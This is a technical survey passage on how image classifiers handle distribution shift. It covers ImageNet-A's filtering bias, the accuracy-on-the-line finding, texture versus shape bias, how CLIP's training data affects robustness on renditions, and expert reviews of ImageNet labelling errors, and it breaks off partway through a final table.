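In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from real photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other sources, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one mistake could appear, and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 tests, 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 after the selection by hand.

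The finished set has 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on them, whereas ordinary networks score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes. The researchers put human accuracy at about 90%. The photographs expose weaknesses that many networks share, including some with quite different designs. ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, which uses the transformer design instead of the older convolutional one, scored 28.2%.

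Test sets built from one network's mistakes are not a fair way to compare networks. Suppose networks A and B each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. They have 60 mistakes in common, and each makes 40 that the other does not. A test set built from A's mistakes contains 100 photographs, on which A scores 0% and B scores 40%. A test set built from B's mistakes would reverse the scores. ImageNet-A was filtered with ResNet-50, so a network that makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50 scores lower on it than an equally accurate network that makes different ones.

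The filter also exaggerates progress. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted ImageNet-A scores against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Part of that rise comes from the use of ResNet-50 to filter the images.

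### Accuracy on the line

On test sets made without such a filter, Taori and colleagues found a much smoother pattern. They collected 204 ImageNet networks and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted pictures against its ImageNet accuracy, using axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training fell close to a straight line, which accounted for nearly all of the variation between networks on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. The networks ranged from AlexNet to designs from 2019, and better designs raised accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted pictures while staying close to the same line.

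*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) extended the finding to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data, but also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test images come from a hospital not used in training. A model's accuracy on images from the training hospitals poorly predicted its accuracy on images from the new one.

Recht and colleagues give an approximate formula for the line between ImageNet and ImageNetV2:

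ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points

The formula lets us separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as a network's accuracy on the shifted pictures minus the accuracy the line predicts. Suppose a network scores 80% on ImageNet. The formula predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so if the network scores 71.6%, its effective robustness is 3 points. Now suppose a second network scores 70% on ImageNet and 62.5% on ImageNetV2. The formula predicts 57.5%, so its effective robustness is 5 points, although it is less accurate than the first network on both sets.

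A developer would still choose the first network. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is the change in a network's accuracy on shifted pictures when a developer applies a technique to it. A technique can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with small changes designed to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that picks the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But it lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average for ResNet-50 networks, because it had reduced their accuracy on ordinary pictures so much.

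Some papers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divides accuracy on the shifted pictures by ordinary accuracy. By that measure, a network exactly on the ImageNetV2 line scores 0.82 if its ImageNet accuracy is 70% and 0.86 if it is 80%, while Taori and colleagues' measure, the distance from the line, is zero in both cases. Among the small networks in Ponnock's study, those trained longer looked more robust by the ratio but less robust by the distance from the line.

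Why there should be a line at all is not settled. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each network has a skill s. The chance that the network gets a picture right depends only on its skill minus the picture's difficulty, and its accuracy on the whole test set works out as

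accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ is 0 in the old test set and 0.5 in the new one, and σ is 1 in both, a network with skill 1 falls from 76% to 64%. A network with skill 2 falls from 92% to 86%. Every network drops, the ranking stays the same, and the better network loses less, much as on ImageNetV2. If one converts each accuracy back into the number inside Φ, the networks lie on an exactly straight line. A line like the real one can therefore appear simply because the new pictures are harder, whatever it is that makes them hard.

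The line is also of limited use for forecasting, because drawing it requires labels for the shifted pictures. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that try to predict accuracy without those labels, for instance from a network's confidence on the new pictures or from how often different networks agree. The tests covered 1,444 trained networks and 29 test sets, including all five described here. Most of the methods ranked networks well on artificially distorted pictures, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

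### Networks that leave the line

Taori and colleagues' collection included 86 networks whose makers had tried to make them robust through special training or design changes. These efforts improved robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet little or not at all. The main exceptions were networks trained on far more data, though even their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. One trained on 300 million of Google's pictures had −0.23, so more data was not enough by itself.

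The results were different on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, where the best of the networks with extra data was 29.1 points above the line. A network with adversarial training and no extra data was 22.7 points above it, and the adversarial training also raised its accuracy on renditions by 5.7 points. A network's accuracy on photographs evidently predicts its accuracy on drawings much less well than its accuracy on other photographs.

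CLIP, which matches pictures to written labels, was far more accurate on almost every new image set than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. In its 2021 paper on CLIP, OpenAI compared the model with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
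| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will score 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. The difference between the two models is largest on ImageNet-A, partly because that test was filtered to keep images that a shallower version of ResNet-101 misclassified. The 51-point difference on ImageNet-R can't be explained this way. CLIP already classified nearly nine in ten ImageNet-R renditions correctly in 2021, so the test now leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

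It is less clear that CLIP copes better with *unfamiliar* pictures. ResNet-101 learned from ImageNet's photographs, so cartoons were new to it, but CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, where cartoons, sketches and paintings are common. Accuracy scores don't show whether a picture's style was new to the network. OpenAI also did not train CLIP on ImageNet's labelled examples, so CLIP's "effective robustness" compares its accuracy on two tests that both differ from its training data. A high value may mean only that its training pictures were more varied than ImageNet's.

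## Controlled experiments on why unfamiliar styles cause errors

Test sets like ImageNet-R and ObjectNet show how much accuracy a network loses but not why, because their pictures differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Some researchers change the picture, for instance by giving an object a different surface while keeping its outline. Others change the training data, for instance by removing the drawings, and train a new model from scratch.

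### Cat shapes with elephant skin

A cartoon mug has the outline of a mug but not its surface, so a network that recognises mugs mainly by their surface will do badly on cartoons, however clear the outline is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, the design that AlexNet and ResNet-50 share. They began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. People and four CNNs recognised nearly all of them, in colour or in grey. When the researchers reduced the objects to black silhouettes or outlines, the CNNs lost much more accuracy than people did.

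This comparison can't show that the missing texture caused the errors, since silhouettes differ from photographs in other ways too. The researchers therefore made fairly natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the colours and surface patterns of another. One result was a cat with the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Ten people and the four CNNs then sorted 1,280 such pictures into the 16 categories. The people saw each picture only briefly and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

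The score is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 100 pictures, the texture's category for 350, and another category for the rest. Its score is 100 out of 450, or 22%, which is also what ResNet-50 scored in the experiment. The other three CNNs scored between 17% and 43%, and people scored 96%. The researchers told ten more people to ignore the shape and go by texture, but they still often answered with the shape.

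Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They suggest that ImageNet itself causes this bias, because a network can do well on it without learning outlines. One network restricted to patches 9 pixels wide still had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

### Removing one kind of detail at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this test. One is that the textures for man-made objects also contained shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies of an object side by side, so the "bottle texture" was full of small bottle outlines. A classifier that answered "bottle" could therefore have been responding to shape.

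Another objection is that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. An experiment in the original paper supports this, because the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the object's outline, on a white background.

The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons probably don't explain the whole gap, since they would have needed a very strong effect on people who were trying to go by texture.

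Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into nine tiles and shuffling them. To disrupt local shape as well, such as the curve of a handle, they shuffled 36 smaller tiles, each about 37 pixels wide. They also removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

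The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network, or the group of people, kept after each change.

| | Less texture | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
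| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. With local shape disrupted, the same design with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But two other newer networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50. EfficientNet was slightly behind it, and MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, kept only 22%. The researchers warn that modern recipes include alterations somewhat like the shuffling, so familiarity with the test may explain part of the improvement.

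The comparison between texture and shape is less clear than it appears in the table, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A harsher filter might have reduced the networks' performance more. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the tiles meet.

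Despite their opposite titles, the two papers largely agree that the standard ResNet-50 relies on small details much more than on how those details are arranged. They disagree about whether to call the details texture or shape. A cartoonist changes both, replacing the glaze with flat colour and the rim with a thick black line, so either account can explain why an ordinary network misclassifies the drawing.

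The training images also affect which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite images, and it relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did. When they trained it on medical images, it relied more on colour.

### Training on repainted photographs

If ImageNet lets a network rely on surface detail, one remedy is to make that detail useless for predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues did this by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A redrawn dog keeps its outline, but its fur might be replaced by Van Gogh's brushstrokes. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81% in the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% when trained on the original pictures.

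Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on a mixture of repainted and original pictures brought it back to 74.6%, and further training on the originals alone raised it to 76.7%. Changing training pictures in this way is called data augmentation.

To test whether repainting made networks more robust, the researchers used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Its error score is scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better. Without training on any of this damage, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and one trained on the mixture scored 69.3.

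Geirhos and colleagues credit the greater use of shape, but their own results make this doubtful. The network with the 81% shape share, trained only on repainted pictures, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It coped better with noise but worse with most kinds of blur. Its lower accuracy on clean photographs partly explains the worse score, so the comparison isn't decisive. Still, the mixture may have helped simply because it made the training pictures more varied. Burgert and colleagues cite later evidence that repainting can improve robustness for reasons unrelated to a preference for shape.

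### Distortions that are rare on the web

Success on ImageNet-C has become hard to interpret because many newer models learn from web pictures that already include its kinds of damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train models like CLIP. They also cite Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who found that augmentations (alterations to training pictures) had improved scores on ImageNet-C because the alterations resembled its damage.

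Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. They tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person judged 600 pictures, viewing each for 2.5 seconds before choosing a category. The table compares the best person on each distortion with the best of the 18 models whose detailed scores the paper lists. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

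| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short vertical strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Light and dark squares | Changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern | 63.4% | 98.6% |
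| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small pieces of other pictures | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, while a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. People averaged 47.0%, and taking the best person's score on each distortion raises that average only to 55.2%. Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal, since people had easily beaten networks on distorted pictures a few years earlier.

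The models' lead comes from the last three distortions. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best people and models were roughly level. Models had a large advantage when shapes or stickers covered the object, but they may not have been recognising it. At the highest strength, these coverings hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the remaining background. For example, a model might label a hidden boat correctly because it can still detect the water.

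People and models also tend to fail on different pictures. The researchers measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If each observer is right 60% of the time, they would be both right or both wrong by chance on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the pictures. If the actual figure is 70%, their error consistency is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.375. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures. The values between people and the tested models were no higher than about 0.45.

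In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether distortions cause errors because they are unfamiliar or because they remove information. They trained a large model further on about 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. Many of the model's earlier errors therefore occurred because it had not learned to use information that the distorted pictures still contained.

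The six distortions may not be equally new to every model. EVA's training included filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest this helped it recognize covered objects. A high score also doesn't show that a model could interpret an unfamiliar style of drawing, because the test uses distorted photographs.

### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP is far more accurate on renditions than ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, but it was also trained on more pictures, on different pictures, and with captions instead of labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of these differences mattered by comparing models' effective robustness.

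To test how captions affect robustness, researchers needed the same pictures with both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training pictures. They trained one model on these pictures with the captions, using CLIP's method, and another with ImageNet's labels. The model trained on captions was less accurate, but both had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

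Next, the researchers removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary labels, which labeled 11% of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions.

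The evidence did not support the other explanations either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so dataset size alone was an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred ways of wording the labels and found no real gain in robustness. Training methods that teach a network to match related items, as CLIP's does, also gave little or no effective robustness when the pictures came from ImageNet. That left the choice of training pictures as the main cause.

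The experiments used much weaker models than OpenAI's, and later evidence suggests that captions may matter somewhat. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP models were consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers, although both improved when the training pictures covered more styles. They suggest that the richer information in captions could explain the difference.

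### CLIP without the drawings

Training pictures could help a model recognise objects in new styles in at least two ways. The model might learn from a wide range of photographs what mugs have in common, and so recognise one in a style it has never seen. Or the training set might contain many cartoons, so that the cartoon style isn't new to the model.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested a narrow version of the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed training pictures that closely resembled test pictures, and CLIP still did well, which ruled out near-copies as the main reason for its performance. But a model trained on thousands of other cartoons has still learned about cartoons, even if none of them looks like the one in the test.

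A year later, a team including some of the same researchers checked the earlier training set and found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million pictures, were still renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). This time they set out to remove all the renditions.

The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of real objects, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted about 200 million pictures from LAION. They kept only the pictures sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some supposed collections of drawings contained photographs.

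They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million pictures. Accuracy on renditions is the average over seven cleaned test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
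| Random sample of web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the one trained on a random sample of the web. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so its training set wasn't simply worse. The two mixtures give clearer evidence of the cause, since replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

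Removing renditions from the training data reduced the model's effective robustness only on renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain new or difficult photographs, the model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full range of web pictures.

They also looked for the mixture of photographs and renditions that gave the highest accuracy on both together. The caption of the paper's chart puts the best ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:1 and 3:1, but the main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1. Only 1:1 fits both statements. The best mixture for a real system depends on what its users upload, so an app that rarely receives drawings has less reason to replace training photographs with them.

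### Learning one style from others

A developer can't collect every style in advance, so it matters whether training on paintings and clip art helps with sketches. Kempf and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models on sets of similar size, made up mainly of photographs plus pictures from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. The table gives accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of classes.

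| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, over 40% of the gain from adding sketches of the tested classes as well. So a model can learn something about sketches from paintings and clip art, but it does considerably better with actual sketches. The effect depends on the combination of styles. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some helped a lot, while others helped little or slightly reduced accuracy.

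Training on sketches of the wrong classes could also lower accuracy. A model trained on photographs of mugs and teapots, but on sketches of teapots only, may learn that a sketch is probably a teapot and then mislabel a sketched mug. This would explain why adding sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%, since those classes were among the possible answers in the test. To check this, the researchers used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

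The method failed on "quickdraw" pictures, which are very simple doodles. A model was trained on doodles of some classes and on pictures of every class in the other styles. It correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from classes with doodles in the training data, and 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. Using only neutral captions made the final features of doodles more similar to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 0.7%. They then compared the model's earlier layers and found that doodles shared fewer of the important neurons with other styles. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so what it learned about a class from photographs did little to help it recognize doodles of that class. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did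 not test whether forcing the layers to share more neurons across styles would improve accuracy.

### Special training for new styles

Domain generalisation methods train a network on several available styles and try to make what it learns carry over to a style it has not seen. Some penalise the network when the style of a picture can be identified from its features, so that a painted mug and a photographed one have similar features.

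These methods have a mixed record. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared many of them under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, done carefully, performed about as well. Earlier papers had often compared methods that used different networks, datasets or rules for choosing the final settings.

Those rules matter because a developer has to choose settings without seeing pictures in the new style. Researchers who choose settings by their accuracy on the test style use information the developer won't have.

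A related problem arises when the training set contains every style but the mix differs between classes. If most of the mugs are photographs and most of the teapots are cartoons, a network may use the style to guess the object. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this problem, made by repainting pictures from 12 datasets. Each dataset has 20 classes in 20 styles, or 400 combinations, and researchers can control how often each combination appears. Waterbirds, a popular earlier test, has only four combinations, made from two kinds of bird and two kinds of background.

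Simple balancing, which makes rare combinations count as much as common ones, remained competitive with more elaborate methods. But the ranking of the methods changed as the number of combinations grew, so the best method on a test like Waterbirds may not be the best for a more varied dataset. The researchers created the styles with style transfer, which gives them control but leaves the object's outline mostly intact, whereas a human cartoonist may enlarge a mug's handle or leave it out.

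### Whether scale only hides the problem

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on web data only appear to generalise to new styles. Their strongest evidence comes from comparing models trained on between 4 million and 57 million pictures. At every size, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random web sample. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures, so applying this result to the largest models is an extrapolation, but the ratio showed no sign of rising as the training sets grew.

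Models do transfer some knowledge between styles, so "illusion" is too strong in one respect. The model trained only on photographs labelled 17.8% of renditions correctly, while guessing would have given less than 1%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in its training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Kempf and colleagues' results on sketches are further evidence of transfer, and the results on LAION-C show that some large models can handle strange distortions.

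A practical reply is that broad training data is a remedy. Someone who uploads a cartoon mug wants the right label, and doesn't care whether the model generalized from photographs or learned from other cartoons. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend more work on the design of training sets. The mixtures above suggest that adding renditions is easy and effective, and it has produced much larger gains than special training methods.

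But this remedy works best for styles that the developer has thought of or that are common on the web. A factory's thermal camera or a new kind of medical scanner may produce pictures that are rare there. Collecting a few examples may not be enough either. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the number of examples needed to close the remaining gap grew roughly in proportion to the size of the gap, and examples from only some classes could make performance worse.

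## Expert reviews of errors between neighbouring categories

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. Calling a teacup a mug lowers the score as much as calling it a bus, and so does giving a correct answer that differs from the official label. Some researchers have examined the misclassified pictures one by one to learn what kinds of mistake remain.

### Five reviewers and 676 apparent mistakes

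In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that one large network made on 20,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. The network, ViT-3B, has nearly three billion weights and was trained on a much larger collection of pictures before it was trained on ImageNet. An earlier team had listed all the labels it considered acceptable for each picture. In 676 cases, the network's answer was not among them.

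The five reviewers were the paper's own authors. In 221 of the 676 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had yet judged it. All five looked at each of these, discussed their disagreements and then voted. They accepted the network's answer or rejected the official label in 140 cases. When they went back over the remaining 536, they dismissed another 158.

The reviewers had to investigate some images before they could judge the label. In one, the network had labelled a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings as a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found that taxis there were the same model with the same style of number plate.

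The reviewers dismissed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) because the classifier's answer was right or arguable, or because the official label was faulty. They sorted the other 378 into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes on the list | 242 | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Giving a listed label to a similar object that is not on the list | 54 | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
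| Naming something that the surroundings suggest | 52 | 13.8% | A desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view |
| Misreading an unusual example of a listed class | 30 | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" |

The reviewers called about 41% of the 378 errors "major", meaning that a person who understands the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. One example is a picture of dough that the network labelled "jigsaw puzzle". The network confused few pairs of classes more than twice, so extra training pictures for a handful of classes would not prevent many of the errors.

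The mix of errors was similar on a second dataset and for a second model, with differences no larger than chance could explain. The reviewers sampled 100 of the same network's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and dismissed 47 as not real errors. Of the remaining 53, only five (9.4%) involved objects outside the list. Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, made 249 real errors on the original pictures, 26 of them (10.4%) on objects outside the list.

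The review could only raise a model's score, because the reviewers looked only at answers that had been marked wrong. If the official label is wrong and the model gives the same label, the answer still counts as correct. The reviewers also say they are not experts on animal species, which matters because 410 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are organisms.

### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Weaker models make too many mistakes to review by hand. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote a program to sort the mistakes and ran it on 962 models. For each apparent error, the program checks possible explanations from least to most serious and stops at the first that fits.

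1. **Overlapping labels.** The program accepts an answer that means the same as the official label or includes it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. **Missing label.** It accepts the name of any other listed object that earlier reviewers found in the picture.
3. **Similar listed class.** The researchers had put most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups that an untrained person might confuse. If the answer and a correct label belong to the same group, the program records a confusion between similar classes.
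4. **Similar unlisted object.** The program looks for an object that resembles the answer but has no label of its own.
5. **Unusual example.** It checks whether Vasudevan's panel had marked the picture as an unusual example of its class.
6. **Misleading surroundings.** It checks whether the answer and a correct label appear together in other ImageNet pictures.
7. **Unexplained failure.** Everything else goes here.

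The fourth step is the most complicated. A model labelled one picture "bicycle-built-for-two", ImageNet's name for a tandem, but the official label was "suit". The program used CLIP's features to find the ten most similar training pictures. Four had labels from the same group as the tandem, such as "moped" and "unicycle", which suggested that the picture contained something of that sort. The program then gathered possible names from that group and from nearby entries in WordNet, including names outside ImageNet's list. CLIP's best match was "safety bicycle", which is not on the list, so the program recorded an out-of-list error. A model had labelled another picture "shopping basket", and CLIP's best match was "shopping cart". That name is on ImageNet's list, so the program ruled out an out-of-list error.

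For ViT-3B, the program attributed 49 of the 378 errors (13.0%) to objects outside the list, close to the panel's 54, but only 20 pictures were in both groups. For Greedy Soups, the program found 28 and the panel 26, with eight in common. The program's totals are therefore more credible than its explanations for single pictures, though even the totals may match the panel's partly by luck. The panel's explanations are also open to dispute. Peychev and colleagues re-examined 85 ViT-3B errors of all kinds that the program and the panel had explained differently, and clearly preferred the panel's explanation in only 32.

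Across the 962 models, out-of-list errors made up a much larger share of the mistakes on man-made objects than of those on organisms, and the share for man-made objects rose faster as models improved. The number of out-of-list errors on man-made objects fell quickly once models exceeded about 93% accuracy, but other kinds of error became rarer too, so the rising share doesn't mean that better models made more out-of-list errors.

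The researchers suggest that ImageNet's list covers the organisms in its test pictures more completely than the man-made objects, and that photographs of man-made objects contain more clutter. If so, the difference comes from ImageNet and may not hold elsewhere. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) note in *Bugs in the Data* that ImageNet lists only one of the world's sixty eagle species, the bald eagle. A classifier with that list would have no label for many birds outdoors.

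### When a neighbour's label is acceptable

Many apparent errors come from how ImageNet's makers checked their labels. They asked workers whether each picture contained a particular class, without telling them what the other classes were. A worker shown a feather boa and asked whether it was a "quill" might reasonably say yes.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined 10,000 validation pictures and found that 2,156 contained objects from at least two listed classes. In 650 of these, most people chose something other than the official label as the main object. A classifier that names the other object has made no recognition error, because the official label is incomplete.

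Overlapping labels are a separate problem, since they give one object two acceptable names. ImageNet lists both "laptop" and "notebook", which people now use interchangeably. Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of classes that no model could tell apart much better than chance. They also asked people the original yes-or-no question again with other plausible labels. For nearly 40% of the pictures, people accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. People accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between them, so the yes-or-no question itself caused some of the ambiguity.

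Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, showed people up to eight possible labels at once. About 29% of the pictures they relabelled contained several listed objects or an object with synonymous labels. Judged by the new labels, ImageNet's official labels were right for only 90.0% of pictures, while two models were right for 90.5%.

Quirks in the official labels can also raise models' scores. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two models that Beyer and colleagues tested matched it 71% of the time. These models had apparently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

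Reviewers do not always agree on which answers are acceptable. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared earlier relabelling studies in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. About 57% of the validation pictures had been checked by more than one study, but the studies that checked a picture all agreed on its labels for only 33% of the set.

### Cup, coffee mug and teacup

ImageNet has classes for "cup" and "coffee mug" but not "teacup". WordNet, the database that supplied the class names, defines a teacup as a cup for drinking tea, so "cup" is a correct but not very specific label for one. Vasudevan's panel decided that a coffee mug is also a cup, but not the reverse. The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

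| Picture | Official label | Classifier's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Coffee mug | Cup | Correct, because the labels overlap |
| Laptop with a coffee mug beside it | Laptop | Coffee mug | Correct, because the official label leaves out the mug |
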